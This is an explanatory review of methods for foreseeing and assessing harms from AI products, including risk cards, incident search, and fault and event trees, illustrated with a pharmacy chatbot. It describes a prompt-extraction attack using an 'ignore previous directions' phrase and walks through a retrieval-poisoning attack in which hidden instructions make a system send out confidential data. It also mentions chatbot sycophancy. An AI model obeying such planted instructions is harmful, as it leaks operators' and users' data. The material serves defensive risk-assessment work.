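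*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) as a bottom-up method. The team takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect. For example, the pharmacy's search tool could fetch an old leaflet, and the model would then accurately quote an outdated dose. FMEA suits the search tool, the content filter and the hand-over to a pharmacist, but it suits the model less well because engineers can't separate a neural network into components with known functions. It can also miss harms that occur while every part of the product works normally, such as those a sycophantic chatbot can cause.

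With a *fishbone diagram*, the team starts from the harm. It writes "customer in hospital after an overdose" at the head of the fish and draws possible causes as the bones: a wrong answer, a confusion between milligrams and millilitres, two products with the same ingredient. Koessler and Schuett consider the method useful for general-purpose models even when much is uncertain, but unsuitable where causes feed back on one another, as when competing developers each cut testing because the other has. Someone also has to think of the harm first. (Fault trees work backwards too, but they belong to the later job of estimating probabilities.)

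All four techniques depend on where the team draws the boundary of the system. If the pharmacy considers only its own website, it will miss the customer who forwards an answer to twenty relatives. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends hazard analysis for AI products but lists fixed boundaries among its main difficulties. It also points out that, outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars, researchers have mostly discussed using these methods on AI without doing so. There is therefore little evidence about which would find the most harms in a chatbot.

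### Learning from past incidents

Past incidents can't be dismissed as far-fetched, as brainstormed harms can. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC, which journalists maintain. But they aren't a representative sample. Ziosi and colleagues note that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract public attention over those that are most probable or most severe. For example, a chatbot insulting a celebrity will probably be recorded, but a customer who takes slightly too much ibuprofen for a month on a chatbot's advice may never connect the stomach pain with the chatbot, let alone report it.

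Similar incidents also recur. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) gathered 478 cases of harm, excluding deliberate misuse, mostly from two incident databases and published taxonomies. Merging those with similar causes and outcomes left 261. From these cases and about 500 other AI applications, they developed a set of charts for spotting a bad idea before anyone builds it. The main question is whether the task needs better performance than a model can realistically deliver. A transcript with mistakes in it is still useful for a voicemail but not for a court hearing. The pharmacy could ask the same question about opening hours and infant doses.

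Reading thousands of incident reports takes too long, so researchers have built tools that find the relevant ones or suggest harms directly. AHA! used a language model to write examples of how a system could harm different groups, and Farsight showed developers incident reports that resembled the prompt they were working on. The later *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) matches incidents to a new product by the product's features as well as by the wording of its description.

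The researchers collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new products. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each incident and product with eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application and the intended users. GPT-4o also rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance, and they trained a small ranking model to predict those ratings. The ranking model scores an incident by adding a weight for each matching feature and more for similar wording. Matching technology type adds the most (1.18), and matching form of interaction, such as voice or text, adds the least (0.49). The user then sees the five highest-scoring incidents.

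For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of the companion chatbot Character.AI could see other people's private conversations. A search based only on wording suggested a dispute over the training data of Adobe's image generator. GPT-4o compared 246 such pairs of suggestions without being told which method produced each, and chose RiskLens's in 86.2% of them. The share was 85.3% for products from the twenty months after the training data ended. Tang and colleagues then added 13 features that 21 test users had found missing, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the new version was chosen in 91.4% of comparisons. They had also changed the judging criteria based on the same users' comments, so the rise from 86.2% may not be a real improvement.

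These percentages are less impressive than they look because GPT-4o was both the teacher model and the judge. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is somewhat reassuring. But even a relevant incident helps only if the assessor would otherwise have missed the harm, and the study couldn't show whether this was the case. The 21 users, mostly graduate students and researchers, rated their own risk assessment plans more highly after using RiskLens, but there was no control group or independent rating of the plans.

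### How people do when they try to foresee harms

Even a good technique achieves little if people don't want to use it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation that had given its data scientists templates for assessing harm. One data scientist skipped the fairness section, another said she would use the templates only if she had to, and one team filled them in afterwards to satisfy clients.

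The researchers then tried "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of a severe and surprising harm from the kind of system the reader works on. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down while the only employee who needs it is inside. Twenty-nine practitioners looked for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or ordinary ones. A language model wrote both kinds. The table gives averages per person, with results from the first task, without stories, in brackets.

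| Stories in the second task | Minutes spent | Harms listed | New categories of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3 (7.5) | 1.31 (1.46) | 0.31 |
| Sticky | 16.6 (5.4) | 2.31 (1.31) | 1.38 |

One participant, who worked on code generation, first said that the societal harms in that field were very low. After reading the stories, they agreed that a model could favour English and work badly on code written by speakers of other languages. Everyone did the task without stories first, so practice may explain part of any change between the two tasks, but it can't explain the difference between the two groups. The researchers counted harms and categories but did not measure how probable the harms were. Even the keener group listed only two or three harms per task, which is very few for a whole project.

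Some teams already ask a language model for more ideas. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes ten workshops in which 54 people discussed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys. Half of the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which was an old model by the time the results appeared. For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Outside raters from law or AI engineering found the assisted teams' risks somewhat more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30). For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42, and the risks were rated about equally plausible and severe. With so few teams, one talkative group could have changed the totals considerably.

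The chatbot teams that had the assistant also felt less anxious afterwards and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend, even though they had found more problems with it. A company should be careful with that effect, because the product is no safer when its assessors feel calmer. Several participants said they preferred to think of their own ideas first and turn to the assistant when they got stuck. One noticed that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short.

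Another difficulty is that the people who understand the model and the people who understand the users often have different jobs. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, tested a web tool in which a developer sets out a plan for an AI system in eight stages. A designer and a product manager then use a checklist to look for harmful choices at each stage. In the full version, a language model also writes comments as imaginary members of the public. Eighteen practitioners in six teams tried the tool on scenarios adapted from real incidents. The designers and managers found an average of 1.9 harmful design choices with Google Docs and an existing guide to modelling harms, 3.7 with the basic tool and 5.6 with the full version. Two of the researchers rated the results without knowing which tool had produced them, and judged the harms found with the web tool more likely but no more severe.

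Tantalaki and colleagues asked a larger group, 251 students, but gave them less freedom. Each student read two of 40 short scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis or hiring, and chose up to two harms from a fixed list based on Shelby's taxonomy. Unsurprisingly, most answers were damage to health for patients and lost opportunities for job applicants. The researchers also tested whether different kinds of bias made people think of different harms. They found clear evidence of this for only one of eight combinations of field and affected party (groups of patients), and weak evidence for four others. They had left social system harms off the list because they are hard to trace to a particular design decision. A survey like this can show which known harms people associate with a fault, but the students couldn't report a harm that the researchers hadn't thought of.

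### A hard case: harms that build up over long conversations

Dependence on a chatbot is a kind of harm that is easy to miss. Eight states have sued OpenAI, accusing it of trying to make users dependent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave them dangerous medical advice. No court has yet decided whether this is true. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people. It mentioned parental controls and also break reminders, which make sense only if long use can be a problem.

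Trust and dependence usually develop over many conversations, and each answer may look harmless on its own. The table shows how an assessor might have identified this harm before launch and what could have prevented it.

| Method | A question that leads to the harm | Why the assessor might not get there |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Could people come to rely on the chatbot too much? | "Reliance" also covers people who believe a wrong answer, and the assessor may stop at that |
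| HAZOP | What if a conversation is much longer than intended? | Nobody has set an intended length |
| SWIFT | What if someone talks to it for five hours every day? | Everyone in the room uses it for work |
| FMEA | What if a safeguard works in the first reply but not in the five-hundredth? | The team tests each component on short conversations |
| Fishbone | What could lead to a user's stay in hospital with delusions? | Nobody has thought of that harm |
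| Incident search | What has happened to people who used similar chatbots? | Slow harms have no obvious date and seldom become reports |

SWIFT looks the most promising, because "timing" and "amount" are among its usual prompts and the team needs no design document to apply them. It would work better with a psychiatrist or a heavy user in the room. The Futures Wheel, one of the methods Govers and colleagues used, might work just as well. The team writes "everyone uses this chatbot" in the middle of a sheet of paper, asks what would happen next, then asks twice more what would follow from that. The first ring of answers might contain "lonely people talk to it every evening" and the second "they see their friends less".

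An incident search could have helped too, since Replika's users were already writing in 2020 that they needed their companions to help them cope with depression. But RiskLens might not have found the connection, because none of its 21 features records how long or how often people use a product.

An assessor who relied on an AI assistant might have done worse. Govers and colleagues noticed that people thought of more systemic and longer-term risks than the AI did, while the AI's risks mostly concerned what the model could do. This was an impression from reading the results, and newer models may be better at identifying systemic and long-term risks. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many developers' safety frameworks also concentrate on a model's abilities and tendencies and pay less attention to how people use it. For instance, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations is part of the product,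 not the model, so an assessment of the model alone could easily leave it out.

Choosing the right question is much easier when you already know the answer, so a fair trial would give each technique to people who had never heard of the harm and count how many found it. The AI LEGO study came close, because its teams worked on real incidents that they didn't recognise. A similar experiment could check whether teams found what had actually gone wrong. Meanwhile, an assessor can at least make a point of asking what each use on the list might do to someone after one message and after six months of daily conversation.

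## Describing a harm so that it can be assessed

An entry such as "wrong dose" in the risk register for a pharmacy's chatbot is too vague to test. It could refer to a parent who gives a child too much paracetamol, or to a man who takes half his prescribed dose of blood pressure medicine because the chatbot confused two strengths of tablet. The two mistakes harm different people at different speeds, and a tester would have to ask the chatbot different questions to find each one.

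RiskCards, which Derczynski and colleagues introduced in March 2023, are the proposal aimed most directly at this problem. Each card is a short, standard record of one risk that states what the risk is, whom it harms, and what must happen before the harm can occur, and gives an example. An assessor picks the cards that fit a product, tries to make the model behave as each card describes, and writes down what happens.

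### Why a card describes a risk and not a model

In making the case for risk cards, Derczynski and colleagues argue that harm taxonomies are too broad for assessing a single deployment, because many of their harms arise only in certain settings. They also argue that model cards are too narrow, because each covers one model, while many models share the same risks. They conclude that assessors need descriptions of individual risks that are more specific than taxonomy categories and that anyone can reuse for other models.

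One category in Weidinger's taxonomy, material harm from false or poor information in areas such as medicine or law, shows that the complaint about taxonomies is fair. It covers both the child's overdose and a wrong deadline for a court appeal, and a tester can't tell from it what to ask or what a harmful answer would look like. A longer taxonomy would mostly add more category names. This is hardly a fault, because the compilers of taxonomies were trying to survey the field, and writers of risk cards still use taxonomies as an index.

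Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way for developers to report how they trained and tested a model, what it is for and where it falls short. Each card covers one model, so if a hundred models will recommend the same quack cure, a hundred developers have to discover and describe the problem separately. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. In 52,983 of the 64,116 cards with such a section, the developer had left the template's request for information in place, so the copying doesn't prove that models share risks.

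Some risks are specific to a particular model. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two image generators, only one of which was trained on pornographic or otherwise unsafe images. A warning about violent or pornographic output may be essential for that model but unnecessary for the other. *RiskRAG* also argues that risk cards discourage people from documenting specific models, and that describing one model would require many cards. Derczynski and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they wanted developers to publish risk cards alongside model cards.

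The risk is a good unit for organizing descriptions of harm, but not test results. A reusable risk card can explain how a chatbot comes to endorse a quack cure, but the finding that one model did so in, say, 12 of 200 conversations belongs in a record of that model and its deployment context. The maintainers of AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, similarly file a recurring failure as a "vulnerability" and a single occurrence, with its evidence, as a "report". They currently give priority to reports and note that the definition of an AI vulnerability is still evolving. This suggests that people find it easier to agree on what happened in a single case than on how to classify it.

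### What goes on a card

A risk card has eight fields.

| Field | What the writer records |
|---|---|
| Title | A short name for the risk |
| Description | A definition, the applications in which the risk appears, and any groups it particularly affects |
| Categorisation | Its place in one or more published taxonomies |
| Harm types | Pairs of a group and a kind of harm, such as "publisher: legal" |
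| Harm references | Laws, publications or real cases that demonstrate the harm |
| Actions required for harm | What has to happen before the output hurts anyone |
| Sample prompt and output | A real exchange that shows the behaviour |
| Notes | Anything else, such as relevant datasets |

The writer needs a credible citation or a clear scenario for the harm references. Derczynski and colleagues encourage peer-reviewed evidence but don't require it, because requiring it would exclude new risks. They also say that a risk may not need a card if nobody has clear evidence of harm. These two pieces of advice conflict for a harm such as dependence on a chatbot, which was easy to imagine in early 2023 but hard to document.

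The writer should leave out the name of the model that produced the sample, because models change quickly and naming one could help attackers. Two cards may cover overlapping risks, such as "hate speech" and "misogyny", if assessors need different levels of detail or people disagree about the harm.

To fill in the harm types, the writer chooses from five groups of people:

- *Model providers* give others access to a model, and may lose their reputation if they misrepresent what it can do.
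- *Developers* come across harmful text in their work and may have to store it.
- *Text consumers* read the output, either directly or somewhere else, such as in a screenshot.
- *Publishers* publish or share the output.
- *External groups* are the people whom the text describes. They may never learn that it exists.

The list comes from earlier research on handling harmful text, and it does not clearly cover everyone a chatbot's answer can harm. The parent who asks the pharmacy's chatbot about paracetamol is a text consumer, but the child who swallows the overdose has not read, published or appeared in the text. An assessor could stretch "external groups" to include the child, or add a sixth group for people harmed by what a reader does.

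There are six kinds of harm, five of them from Shelby's taxonomy: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social system harms. Derczynski and colleagues added *legal* harm, which covers breaches of copyright and text that is illegal to produce or own in some countries, such as blasphemy. Physical injury has no category of its own. In Shelby's taxonomy, damage to health is a subcategory of interpersonal harm, so the overdose would go under the same heading as a breach of privacy.

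Listing each harm with the group it affects makes it easier to find the cards relevant to a new product. A newspaper planning to print AI-written articles could look up every card that lists a legal harm to publishers.

The field for required actions is probably the most useful. A hundred fake comments about a new road, for example, mislead nobody until someone posts them as the views of real residents. Derczynski and colleagues advise looking for situations in which the same text would do no harm. Each condition the harm depends on is also a place where a safeguard could work, such as a limit on how many comments one person can post on the website.

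The card has no field for probability or severity. This is reasonable for a card that people will reuse in different deployment contexts, but the procedure for assessing a single deployment also has no step for estimating either.

### Two worked cards

Derczynski and colleagues completed a card for *prompt extraction*, in which a model reveals its confidential instructions. In the sample exchange, a user tells the model to ignore its previous directions and return the first 50 words of its prompt. The model replies with its maker's name (which the researchers replaced with an invented one), the date its knowledge ends, the current date and the fact that it cannot browse the web.

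According to the card, the developer may suffer social and financial harm and the provider may suffer legal harm, but only if an outsider recognises the information as genuine and acts on it. From these conditions, a developer can see that one safeguard is to keep valuable information out of the prompt, which is much easier than blocking every possible trick for extracting it.

The rest of the card is less convincing. One of its two references is a blog post about an extraction that, as Derczynski and colleagues note, leaked nothing of value. The post shows that the hazard is real, but not that it has harmed anyone. The card puts the risk in a category about inferring private information, which doesn't fit a company's trade secrets well. The card's term "financial" is not one of the six kinds of harm, so a search using the official terms would miss it.

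The card for *hate speech* covers derogatory speech about a group with a shared identity. It lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group and legal harm to the publisher. The legal harm arises only if the publisher releases the text without disavowing it, while the other harms come from the text itself. For the card's sample, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence about a racial group, and the model completed it with an insulting generalisation.

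"Psychological" is another term that is not on the list of six. The card also classifies the risk under stereotyping, while the accompanying explanation classifies it under demeaning social groups. Either is defensible, but the discrepancy suggests that two assessors may classify the same risk differently, even when one of them designed the categories.

### How to assess a model with the cards

The procedure has eight steps:

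1. **Define the assessment.** The team describes the product in a sentence or two, such as a web page that translates whatever text a user enters. It records the exact version of the model, the interface through which it will test the model, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the outputs vary.
2. **Select the cards.** The team asks who will use the product, in which languages, what they will type into it, who will see the output and who is liable if something goes wrong. For a general-purpose model it may have to use every card.
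3. **Choose the assessors.** They must know enough to recognise the harm. To judge a leak of business secrets they need to know the law and company policy, and the best experts on stereotypes about a group are its members. The team also records their backgrounds and any conflicts of interest, and plans how to protect them from the effects of reading harmful text for hours.
4. **Plan the probing.** For each card, the team decides what to try and for how long.
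5. **Probe the model.** The assessors do this by hand, using the sample prompt only as a starting point. They can paraphrase it, repeat it, change the settings, or ask for the answer as a poem.
6. **Record the results.** This includes the prompts that failed to produce harmful output, and the number of attempts.
7. **Write a report.** It says who carried out the assessment, when, and what they found.
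8. **Contribute back.** The team adds new prompts and new risks to the public collection.

Recording the failed attempts is good practice because three harmful answers in ten attempts are much more worrying than three in ten thousand, but teams could easily skip this step.

The procedure gives no minimum number of attempts and no pass mark. Derczynski and colleagues deliberately left the probing vague to avoid limiting what assessors would try. The drawback is that one team can spend twenty minutes on a card and another a week, and both will have followed the procedure. Derczynski and colleagues also warn that an assessor who works for the model's provider has a conflict of interest, which a standard format can reduce but not remove.

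### The starter set

To give assessors a starting point, Derczynski and colleagues collected risks from 13 earlier works and merged similar ones into a list of about 70 entries, ranging from profanity to weapon instructions. They wrote cards for risks with a documentable harm. The pharmacy could use several entries immediately, such as quack medicine, bad medical advice and support for changing a user's medication. Another entry is failing to challenge harmful and incorrect assumptions, which is close to the sycophancy that OpenAI, two years later, failed to test for.

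The set is in English, and its sample exchanges come from models of 2022 and early 2023, including two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, so today's models will often respond differently. The entries concern things a model might write. None covers an AI agent that deletes a customer's files or orders the wrong medicine, because few people were then using language models for such tasks.

The researchers put the set in the public domain so that companies and universities would not control which risks counted. They acknowledged that it would therefore need enough volunteers to keep it going.

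### Whether people or programs should judge the outputs

Derczynski and colleagues wanted people to do the assessing, and they had four objections to automated scoring:

- Programs miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. They also apply values that are hard to inspect, because the definition of "toxic" depends on the examples in their training data.
- They work best in languages with plenty of data, mainly English.
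- They become outdated. Some filters treated "toot" as profanity, which caused trouble when users of the social network Mastodon adopted it as their word for a post.
- Assessors who see only a score stop learning how the model fails. The program will go on producing scores after the test has become useless, so nobody may notice.

Human assessors are expensive. Derczynski and colleagues conceded that small companies might not be able to afford the manual work their method requires, and that reading harmful text all day is bad for assessors. People are also inconsistent, sometimes more so than programs.

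*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) compared automated grading with human grading on reports by Redo.io, a non-profit that helps people in California challenge their sentences on grounds of racial disparity. Ordinary software calculates the statistics in each report, and a language model explains them for lawyers. A second language model, from a different company, graded 30 of these reports 15 times each on nine criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. Three human experts graded each report once.

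The automated grader's overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The experts' scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha can be low when nearly all the scores are high, as many were here. But the grader was not necessarily right. It gave full marks on the three criteria about sample size, where the experts averaged 0.80, and 0.75 for explaining the limitations of the data, where the experts gave 0.96. Its scores never varied on four of the nine criteria, so it may have been giving the same mark on those regardless of what a report contained.

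Komarla and Szymanski concluded that their criteria were too vague, so they decided to revise the system before releasing it. They recorded the agreement figure and their interpretation on a card so that a later reader could interpret the figure differently. They tested legal reports, not harmful outputs, but vague instructions would cause the same problem with risk cards. If three assessors can't agree on whether an answer "promotes quack medicine", the card needs a better definition.

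Modern graders weaken some of the objections from 2023. Assessors can give a language model a written definition of the harm, which anyone can read, and update it when the language changes. These models also work in far more languages than the old filters did. The objection about learning still applies, because it doesn't depend on how good the grader is.

Researchers have also tried to automate writing the cards. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that takes a proposed use of AI and one of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository and turns them into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in voice control for cars". The system splits the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence on each, and calculates whether the evidence supports the claim.

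To test LITMUS, the researchers had a language model rewrite 200 real incidents as product descriptions, as though nothing had gone wrong yet. They also had ChatGPT invent 120 cases in which a given risk didn't apply. LITMUS identified the risk in 196 of the 200 incidents but also found a risk in 33 of the 120 invented cases. The open model GPT-OSS-120B, which did no searching, identified the risk in 199 of the incidents and found a risk in 32 of the invented cases. So the searching didn't make the verdicts more accurate, but it did provide real sources, whereas only a third of GPT-OSS-120B's citations had the title of an actual paper.

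The wording of the claim also mattered. When the researchers asked LITMUS to check that something was *not* a risk, it missed 23 of the real incidents instead of 4, and raised 11 false alarms instead of 33. The open model raised 55 false alarms. Tirupathi and colleagues call their system consistent, and by comparison it is, but an assessor might well get a different card by rephrasing the question.

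One of Tirupathi and colleagues' sample cards shows why a person still has to read the results. For a tool that analyses data from a fleet of vehicles, LITMUS listed exposure to toxic content as a risk, with a probability of 0.98. Its evidence was that AI training data from public websites often contains toxic text. The 0.98 measures how well the source supports the claim, not how likely the tool's users are to encounter toxic content. Tirupathi and colleagues say that the system doesn't estimate likelihood or impact, and that it will tend to miss risks nobody has written about.

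It would be sensible for people to look for new failures and for programs to count the known ones. NVIDIA describes its own testing in roughly this way, with human red-teamers exploring and looking for novelty while automated tests provide the repetition. To keep learning, the assessors could also read a random sample of the conversations the program has graded, including those it passed.

### AI Risk Profiles

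Six months after risk cards appeared, *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) proposed a report on a whole AI system. Sherman and Eisenberg worked at Credo AI, which sells tools for managing AI, and wrote mainly for people who buy or regulate AI systems.

| | Model card | Risk card | AI Risk Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model | One risk, in any model | One AI system |
| Usual author | The developer | Anyone | The developer or an outsider |
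| Main evidence | The developer's tests | References and a sample exchange | Published documents and test results |
| Best suited to | Choosing and using a model | Testing a product | Choosing a supplier |

A profile has an introduction, an analysis of risks and safeguards, a summary of test results, and a list of the laws and standards that the system satisfies. Its writer considers nine categories of risk: misuse, legal compliance, effects on society and the environment, transparency, fairness, long-term and existential risk, performance, privacy, and security. In each category, the writer looks for plausible scenarios, including uses the developer did not intend.

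Sherman and Eisenberg wrote profiles of five products: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models for developers, Microsoft Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the image generator Midjourney. They used only public information and did not work with the companies. They point out that this independence made it easier to include embarrassing facts, but that a developer would know more about the system and its tests. A jointly written profile might have both advantages, as long as the developer could not delete anything.

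Each profile centres on a table that shows, for each of the nine categories, whether there is a risk and whether the developer has a safeguard. Sherman and Eisenberg admit that this yes-or-no format could mislead readers, because it gives a remote possibility the same weight as an immediate problem. In their example, a language model already applies racial stereotypes in hiring and might one day learn to acquire resources for itself. They considered numerical scores, but without data on actual harm the numbers would mostly reflect the writer's opinions.

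The pharmacy could use profiles to choose between suppliers. It would then need something like risk cards to test the chatbot it had bought, because no profile of a general-purpose model covers what happens when a worried parent asks about paracetamol.

### What became of the two proposals

Neither format has become a standard, and there is little sign that developers use either when deciding whether to release a model. The starter set depended on volunteers, but few contributed. Ecosyste.ms' *Language Model Risk Cards*, a page that tracks the set's online repository, shows that only 30 people had bookmarked the repository by March 2025 and that nobody had changed it since May 2024.

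Risk cards have had more influence through garak, a free program that scans language models for weaknesses. Eight of its many tests come from risk cards, and each of the eight links to its card. Derczynski started garak, and NVIDIA now maintains it. It had 4,420 bookmarks in May 2025 (Ecosyste.ms) and about 9,400 by autumn 2026 (Rubinlake, *Garak Evaluar*).

These eight tests, which contain 27 fixed prompts in total, illustrate the objections to automated scoring. The test for quack medicine consists of one question about a dubious treatment, and garak scores the answer by looking for keywords, which can easily confuse a warning with a recommendation. Another test checks whether a model encourages people to think of it as human. Its prompts include a question about how the model likes its steak, and any first-person pronoun counts as a failure, so the answer "I am a computer program and have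 never eaten a steak" would fail. According to the documentation, not all of these tests are relevant to every system, and contributions of better ones are welcome. Rubinlake, a consultancy, advises companies not to base a release on garak's scores alone.

Other researchers have mostly borrowed the idea of a standard record but not the cards themselves. *BenchmarkCards* (2024), a format for documenting tests of language models, cites the risk card proposal. The creators of LITMUS call its output risk cards, but they cite AI Risk Profiles rather than Derczynski and colleagues. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also cites the profiles, though citing a format is weak evidence of using it.

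Model cards have lasted better, despite their empty sections. One likely reason is that a model card appears next to the model people are about to download, and someone has the job of writing it. According to its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, NVIDIA identifies the hazards of each use of a product, scores them, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and stores the results in its model cards.

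Rao and colleagues designed RiskRAG to improve model cards by adding the context that risk cards provide. It searches 2,672 model cards with original text on risks and 649 real incidents, then drafts a report that sorts a model's risks by use and suggests safeguards. In a trial with 50 developers, 74% preferred the report to an ordinary model card for deciding whether to adopt a model for hiring. In a second trial, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models, and those with the report gave better reasons and were more cautious. Neither trial compared the report with a set of risk cards, so they don't show which format describes harms better.

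A card can also become wrong without anyone editing it, if the system it describes changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a record of a deployed AI agent that stops being valid when the agent changes in an important way. Derczynski and colleagues expected people to update or retire old cards, but did not specify what should prompt this. If the pharmacy gave its chatbot a memory of past conversations, such a rule would require someone to reread every card, including those for harms that were impossible before the change.

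## Tracing how a model leads to harm and estimating the risk

Risk cards leave out probabilities, which the pharmacy needs to judge whether its chatbot would cause many overdoses, a few or none.

A *risk pathway* is the sequence of events by which a hazard leads to a harm. In the pharmacy's case, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a four-year-old, the chatbot replies with the adult dose, the parent doesn't check the packet, and the child swallows too much. Like the conditions on a risk card, these events show where a safeguard could work. They also show that the pharmacy doesn't know how many parents check the packet, which is an important gap.

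People who work on AI often call this *threat modelling*, but in computer security the term means taking an attacker's point of view to look for ways into a system being protected. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in AI it sometimes refers to the threats a system poses to everyone else. A security analyst would ask how someone could steal customers' records from the pharmacy's chatbot, whereas the overdose involves no attacker. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway" for this reason.

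### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers draw pathways in two directions. In a *fault tree*, they start from the harm and work backwards, asking at each level what could have caused the event above. They join causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough. A small fault tree for the overdose might look like this, with invented probabilities for each question a parent asks:

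- A child swallows an adult dose. This takes both:
  - The chatbot states the adult dose. This takes either:
    - The search tool fetches the adult leaflet (1%)
    - The model misreads the children's leaflet (2%)
  - The parent doesn't check the packet (10%)

If the two faults are unrelated, the chance of avoiding both is 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, so the chatbot gives a wrong answer 2.98% of the time. Multiplying by the 10% of parents who don't check gives 0.298%, or about three overdoses per thousand questions.

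In an *event tree*, engineers start from an early event and work forwards, adding a branch wherever more than one thing could happen next. Suppose parents ask 100,000 such questions a year, so the chatbot gives 2,980 wrong answers. Suppose also that when a parent doesn't check, there is an 80% chance that someone notices the mistake after the first dose.

| What happens after the wrong answer | Cases a year |
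|---|---|
| The parent checks the packet and ignores the chatbot | 2,682 |
| The parent gives one dose before someone notices | 238 |
| The parent repeats the dose for several days | 60 |

The pharmacy can use the fault tree to find causes it could fix, and the event tree to pick out the 60 cases most likely to end in hospital. Working forwards may also reveal consequences that starting from an overdose would not. For example, some of the 2,682 parents who caught the mistake may stop believing the chatbot's correct answers.

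*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both trees to a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear power stations. Like failure mode and effects analysis, the trees suit the pharmacy's search tool better than its language model, whose wrong answers may look just like its right ones.

### Estimating in bands

The pharmacy could replace its invented percentages with real ones by testing the chatbot and surveying parents. But assessors often have no such data for a harm that has never happened. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks them for rough bands instead of exact probabilities.

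Assessors look for hazards in a system's capabilities, such as planning; its knowledge of particular fields, such as biochemistry; and its *affordances*, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet. They imagine one of these features at the highest level plausible for the system, keep the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. If the pharmacy connected its chatbot to the ordering system, a misreading that used to produce a wrong sentence could send a customer the wrong medicine. Assessors consider both the harm a system could do by making mistakes and the harm it could do by performing a dangerous task well.

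They then trace a pathway through six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate these with an attack on an AI system that looks things up in a collection of documents.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source | The system can add outside documents to its collection |
| Hazard close to the source | Someone could slip in a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes and stores the document |
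| Propagation (how the risk spreads or grows) | The system retrieves it during a routine query and follows the instructions |
| Hazard close to the harm | The system sends confidential data to an outsider |
| Area of life affected | People's privacy and security |

Assessors can work through the elements forwards, with the help of event trees, or backwards, with the help of fault trees. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for the likelihood:

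P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given the misuse)

With invented values of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.1, the result is 0.004, or 1 in 250. An assessor would record only the band, say "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100", and combine it with a band for severity. The bands typically span a factor of ten or more, so moderate errors often make no difference. If misuse were twice as probable, the result would be 0.008, still in the same band. If it were three times as probable, the result would be 0.012, one band higher. A small disagreement about a probability therefore has no effect when the result is near the middle of a band, but can move it a whole band when it is near an edge.

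The formula doesn't fit the overdose in the pharmacy example, because the parent isn't misusing the chatbot. An assessor could replace the middle term with the probability that the chatbot makes the mistake, and the last term with the probability that someone acts on the mistake and harm results.

When assessors disagree, they examine each other's reasoning and choose the highest estimate that seems reasonable. This makes them less likely to underestimate a danger, but the result is a cautious figure rather than a best guess, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate made without that rule. Wisakanto and colleagues also choose to cover many risks roughly rather than a few precisely. Murray and colleagues object that the resulting choice of scenarios could be overwhelming.

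### Pathways without numbers

Chin's method has no probabilities at all. For each of six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and a gradual loss of human control, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- *intent*: whether anyone means to cause harm
- *competency*: whether the model succeeds at something dangerous or fails at something useful
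- *entity*: whether people or AI systems act
- *polarity*: whether one agent is involved or several
- *linearity*: whether causes follow one another in a line or feed back on each other
- *reach*: whether the harm falls on outsiders
- *order*: whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect

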